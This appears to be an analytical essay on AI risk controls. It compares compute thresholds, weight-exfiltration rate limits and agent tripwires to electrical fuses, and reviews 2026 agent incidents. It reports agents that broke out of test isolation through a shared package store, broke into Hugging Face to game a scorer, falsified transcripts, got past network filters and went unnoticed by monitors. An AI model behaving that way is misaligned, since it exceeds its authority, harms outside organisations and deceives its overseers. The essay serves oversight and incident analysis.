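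Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting its training data, which usually makes it more capable, and more capable models are usually riskier. The errors at each link accumulate. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, their correlation would be only 0.8³, or about 0.51.

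Proponents of compute thresholds defend them as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks the concentration of a contaminant before deciding whether to study a site in detail. A crude measure is good enough if a false alarm leads only to some extra tests. Capability tests would be a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet.

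The misses are harder to defend, because a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may never be examined more closely. Heim and Koessler reply that developers cannot easily evade a compute threshold, since using less compute with the same method produces a weaker model. They regard better methods as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That is fair to the developers, but a dangerous model below the threshold is just as dangerous if its developer never intended to evade it.

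Hooker expects developers to exploit gaps in the rules, and cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how training a model on the outputs of a stronger one can give it comparable abilities with much less compute. Developers may do this for purely commercial reasons, because compute is expensive.

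Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts to the models released each year, and would combine compute with several measures of performance. A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable and help it decide which models to examine first, but it does not establish the point at which models become dangerous. If every model released in a year were dangerous, a rule that picked the top tenth would miss nine tenths of them.

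### Computation after training

The laws also place no duties on inference, the computation a model performs each time it answers, according to a review of existing thresholds in *Beyond Training* (2026). Yet a weaker model can often make up for less training by working longer on each problem. If it solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts and can check its answers, 60 independent attempts give it about a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

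*Beyond Training* suggests that more inference could let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that improvements after training were worth 5 to 20 times the training compute, and doubted that these improvements would let a model skip several generations. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* gives a more recent example, in which a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters performed as well as OpenAI's o3-mini once it used a new method of combining its own attempts. But o3-mini was one of OpenAI's smaller models, so the result does not show that a small model can catch up with the largest ones.

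Inference is easy to meter, and companies already meter it to bill their customers. But total computation is a poor measure of danger, because a million people asking for recipes can use as much as one long attack on a company's network. The computation used on a single task would be a better measure, though a long mathematical proof might use as much as an attack.

### Slowing down a thief

Outbound network traffic is much closer to electric current, at least for one kind of harm, the theft of a model's weights. Weights are the parameter values that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model on other computers without the developer's filters or monitoring. The thief has to get a very large file out. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up 1 terabyte.

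Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the company's model weights. If someone starts sending out unusual amounts of data, the security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and experimental. It introduced them with its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, as part of a set of more than 100 new security controls.

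Suppose the limit is 10 gigabytes a day. A thief then needs

1,000 GB / 10 GB per day = 100 days

to remove 1 terabyte. If the company is confident of finding an intruder within 30 days, any limit below about 33 gigabytes a day will stop the theft before it is complete. These figures are illustrative, but a real company can do the same calculation with its own. As with I²t, a rate and a duration combine into a total that an engineer can compare with a known limit.

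A limit on outgoing data satisfies most of the six conditions that make a fuse work. The theft can succeed only if the data leaves, so blocking the transfer prevents it. The company can base the limit on the size of its own file, without studying past thefts. The harm increases with the amount stolen, and the cut-off can act before most of the file has left.

Unlike a short circuit, the thief can react to the limit, but this gains little. Sending only 1 gigabyte a day to avoid attention would take 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. If training efficiency improves 6-fold each year, the compute needed to train an equally capable model would fall more than a hundredfold in that time. Shrinking the file would help the thief more, so a cautious company would base the limit on the smallest useful version.

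The other difficulty is that a working model must send out its answers. An answer of 500 tokens is roughly 2 kilobytes of text. A service that sends a billion of them a day transmits 2 terabytes, twice the size of the weights in the example, so a limit on its total traffic would be too loose to stop the theft. A single server that sends a million answers transmits only 2 gigabytes, well below a limit of 10 gigabytes. But limits on each server are not enough if data can leave through many servers at once, so the company also has to watch where the traffic goes and whether it matches the answers users requested.

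Anthropic hopes to lower the limits until it is very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who has taken over much of its network. It has also found setting limits useful because it had to find out how data was leaving its systems. Eventually, it may keep the weights on computers with no outside connection.

People can still bypass the network, for example by carrying out a disk, so Anthropic also requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. It designed the ASL-3 protections to guard against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. The traffic limits also don't stop a customer from misusing the model through the normal service, because harmful answers are no larger than harmless ones.

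### Limits on agents

An operator can set similar limits on an agent. The operator can list the computers the agent needs to contact and block connections to all others, cap the agent's spending, and stop it after a certain time. A simple program can enforce all three of these technical tripwires.

A spending cap directly limits one kind of loss. Suppose an agent can rent computers at $3 an hour each, and a fault makes it start 100 of them on Friday evening. By Monday morning, 60 hours later, the bill is $18,000. A $60 cap would have limited the loss to $60. But the cap has to cover all of an operator's agents together, since 300 agents with a $60 cap each can also spend $18,000.

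A limit on run time restricts what an agent can achieve, just as AISI's token limit held down models' scores on its hacking tasks. But a time limit also stops long jobs that the operator wants done, and no choice of limit separates those jobs from harmful ones.

A list of permitted connections comes closest to a fuse, because the number of connections outside the list should be zero. The list depends on the filter that enforces it, and agents got past network filters in 2026. The number of blocked attempts is also a poor guide to how serious they are. One agent might try 50 times to download harmless software from an unlisted site, while another tries once to reach a stranger's server. The operator can safely block all 51 attempts. Stopping an agent altogether is more disruptive, since an agent halfway through moving a company's records may leave some in the old system and some in the new.

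Many harms leave all of these readings normal, because the connections, cost and run time are the same as for harmless work. An agent with permission to edit a database can delete it in under a second, for a fraction of a cent, without contacting any other computer. It can send a customer a false statement through the company's own email system, or report that a safety test passed when it failed. A chatbot can give a poisoner instructions in one short answer.

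## What was noticed, and when, in the AI incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond what their operators had allowed, and some broke into other organisations' computers. Reports on these incidents record what people noticed, how long it took them and whether they then stopped the agents. In the best-documented case, OpenAI staff saw agents misbehaving more than six weeks before the break-in, but the work continued.

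### Early warnings at OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to find out how much the models could do, but it had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

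In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the behaviour back to 20 April, when agents first wrote a file of their own to an internal store of software packages that many of them shared. On 12 May, an agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and over time others used the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission.

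On 27 June, the day after agents had made themselves administrators of the store, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network and raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the scan to ExploitGym agents, found the message board and advised that the test did not need to stop. They may have done so because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so signs of an attack can look like the test working as intended. Arc-fault breakers have a similar problem, since the normal current through a lamp dimmer can look like a dangerous arc.

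On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it stopped working. The engineers who investigated found an unauthorised administrator. They took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, when the rebuilt store had been running for about 47 hours. Unlike a fuse, which responds to excess current whatever its cause, the repair addressed only one flaw.

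Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although on-call staff had found it a week earlier.

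### Who stopped the break-in

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several alerts taken together exposed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they got in.

Hugging Face then wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. The blocking was a false trip during an emergency, and a company without a substitute ready would have lost time.

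On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the breach, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, more than eight days after the first data left Hugging Face. It flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, where agents were still active. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the activity to the Hugging Face breach. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who also say that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained.

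Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 on 19 July, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created another administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, they solved one of the test's tasks.

The shutdown then took days. OpenAI blocked the test completely on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. Staff later found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI had no equivalent of a house's main switch, so it had to find out what was running before it could turn it off. It is now building tools to halt every run of a given kind at once.

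Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had already stopped early on 12 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) think an outside process probably ended these runs, but they do not know what it was. The largest interruption of the attack may therefore have had nothing to do with safety.

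### The other cases

OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, a public health-insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the earliest of these tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

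OpenAI agents also took over a German wiki in an episode that closely resembled the lead-up to the Hugging Face attack. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, though unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

OpenAI reacted much faster in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September, it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, so accounts differ on what prompted it. OpenAI said it would resume training only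 once it was confident in its additional safeguards. As of 7 October, there were no reports that it had resumed.

| What happened | First sign or notice | Who noticed | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents begin leaving messages in a shared store, 12 May | An agent seen using the message board and going online, about 26 May | An OpenAI team | About two weeks | Agents continued to use the store |
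| Agents take control of the store, 26 June | Alert about a network scan, 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | One day | Test continued |
| The store fails, 4 July | The failure itself, and an alert on 5 July | OpenAI's responders | One day | Store rebuilt, tests resumed 7 July |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | Several security alerts taken together | Hugging Face | About two days | Access cut off, 13 July |
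| The same break-in, seen from OpenAI | Alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | OpenAI | Eight days | Test runs stopped the same day, link found 20 July |
| OpenAI agents access a Medicare portal, 18 June | Known to OpenAI in August | OpenAI | At least six weeks | Government told, 10 September |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations, in tests dating back to April | Public disclosure, 30 July | Anthropic | At least three months from the earliest test to disclosure | Disclosure |
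| An OpenAI agent gets past a network filter, 20 September | A forbidden connection | OpenAI | At most five days to the wider pause | Run stopped, then a wider pause |

The September event is the closest to a blown fuse. An agent that was supposed to stay offline connected to a chatbot and asked it one question. This probably did little harm, but OpenAI stopped the run. A residual-current device likewise cuts the power over a small leak, because almost no current should leak from the circuit. OpenAI had responded much more weakly to the same kind of event in May, so its willingness to act had changed more than the signal.

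### Why the agents did it

People noticed network scans, failed services, forbidden connections and unusual account use. They worked out the agents' reasons later, and their explanations changed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in August.

Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, reached a different conclusion after six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

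An AI model sorted the motives of 100 agents that had joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check this sorting in detail and warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

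The agents had also misunderstood the test. They had found a way to work out the hidden string for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had no such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the string, without attacking anyone.

This matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to discourage an agent that wants to study the scorer. It makes no difference to deciding whether to stop the attack, since agents were inside another company's computers either way.

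A detector for harmful intent might have detected nothing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents broke in to get a good score. Many recognised that they had no permission. One wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part. A monitor for agents knowingly exceeding their authority would have had much more evidence to work with.

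### Could a monitor have read their reasons in time?

The agents' reasons were recorded during the attack, but OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on employees' use of its coding agents and gave less attention to research runs like these. The motive was therefore discovered late as much because of where OpenAI was looking as because motives are hard to observe.

The agents' reasoning was in one respect more reliable than the record of their actions. Many agents aimed to falsify that record to fool a scorer they imagined, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain small falsifications. They did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning, which would support keeping graders away from the chain of thought. They cannot rule out having missed more skilful falsifications. OpenAI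 says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both accounts can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read.

OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI improved its searches after learning what had happened, and it doesn't say how often the monitor would have raised false alarms in other tests. OpenAI also says that the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' answers in ExploitGym. Since the test consists of attacking software, the filters would presumably have flagged honest attempts too, so their alarms could not have shown which agents had left the test.

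A simple count of messages between agents might have worked better. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents, so the count should have been zero. The first message after the rebuild came about two and a half days before the break-in. But the agents could leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install software. An instrument would have had to distinguish messages from ordinary requests, which takes some interpretation, as with an arc-fault breaker.

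Two other quantities were easy to measure but less directly connected with the harm. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely as any other to be discussed. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Like the age of a house, these quantities can help people decide where to look for danger but not when to shut something off, because many agents with hard tasks and plenty of time stayed within bounds.

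### When doubt stops the run

OpenAI now expects staff paged by a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

Such a rule would have made a large difference on 19 July. If it had taken half an hour to notify the staff and they had spent another half hour in doubt, they would still have paused the runs at about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the 956 secrets.

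The effect on 27 June is less certain. The alarm was genuine, and the staff understood its cause, but they judged that the test could continue. People who expect odd behaviour in a hacking test could dismiss a similar alarm well within 30 minutes. OpenAI plans to define in advance which behaviour requires escalation, including unauthorised contact between agents. That should leave less to the judgement of whoever is on duty.

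### How often agents overstepped under test

The number of incidents shows little about how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many runs passed without trouble. AISI counted both in July 2026, when it ran agents 122 times with access to the live internet and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. That is 8.2 percent of runs, but with so few runs, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent.

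Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an agent created false online identities. AISI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so the rate does not apply to agents that book travel or edit spreadsheets.

The 19 actions were concentrated in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had fallen at random, they would have affected about 18 runs. An agent that overstepped once was evidently more likely to do so again. Stopping each of the 10 runs at its first unsanctioned action would have prevented 9 of the 19. The other 10 would still have happened, because this kind of cut-off acts only after an agent has overstepped.

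A rate this high makes alarms far more trustworthy than those of a public filter. Take 1,000 runs like AISI's, in which 82 agents overstep. A detector that catches 80 percent of them and trips on 1 percent of the other runs gives

true alarms: 82 × 0.80 ≈ 66

false alarms: 918 × 0.01 ≈ 9

About seven in eight alarms would be correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the earlier example of a public filter. A developer can therefore reasonably stop a hacking test at every alarm, although the same policy would be intolerable for customers' conversations. Interrupting a test is also less disruptive than interrupting a service, since the developer can usually run the test again.

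### A release stopped by tests

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone outside the company could use it, because the model had done poorly in internal tests of deception and of staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Reuters reported this, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

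This is the clearest exception to the pattern in which people see an act and work out the reasons later, because deception itself counted against the model before release. It also shows how a test can be useful even if models recognise it as a test. A model that exceeds its authority in front of testers has shown that it will do so in at least some circumstances, which gives the developer good reason to delay release.

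However, OpenAI had time to consider the results, and the decision was about a product that customers did not yet have. The tests did not have to catch a particular lie as it was told. Models can also do harm without being released. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so a test before release would not have stopped it.

### What the reports leave out

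The apparent pattern depends partly on which events come to light. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, which the victim has reason to publish, while a successful lie may leave no evidence. If agents had deceived their operators throughout the year without being caught, the list of incidents would be the same. Even the spies of GTG-1002, whose purpose was harmful from the start, gave themselves away by sustained activity.

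Recent events are also under-represented. If an agent had entered a government system on 1 August and the news had taken as long to reach the government as it did in the Medicare case, officials would have heard on 24 October, too late for a list compiled at the beginning of that month.

Developers do not find everything either. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six groups of outside investigators found more than 10 previously undisclosed websites that agents had used to communicate against their instructions. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI amended its published account of the Hugging Face attack to add that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Corrections like this are normal in a long investigation and are a reason not to treat the first version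 as complete.

The main facts of the break-in are fairly well established, because Hugging Face published its account before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and the stolen credentials matched on both sides. There is much less outside evidence about what happened inside OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and believe that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what they note. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which left out the first warnings in May and the events of 19 July, and it could remove any unpublished information from their report. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their editing.

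Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed.

METR wants independent investigators to find out, after a serious incident, whether an agent tried to deceive people, whether it would have done worse in other circumstances and which part of its training was responsible, according to The Decoder. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. For now, outsiders learn most of what they know from the companies. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh describes this as "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI" and calls for tougher controls and oversight.
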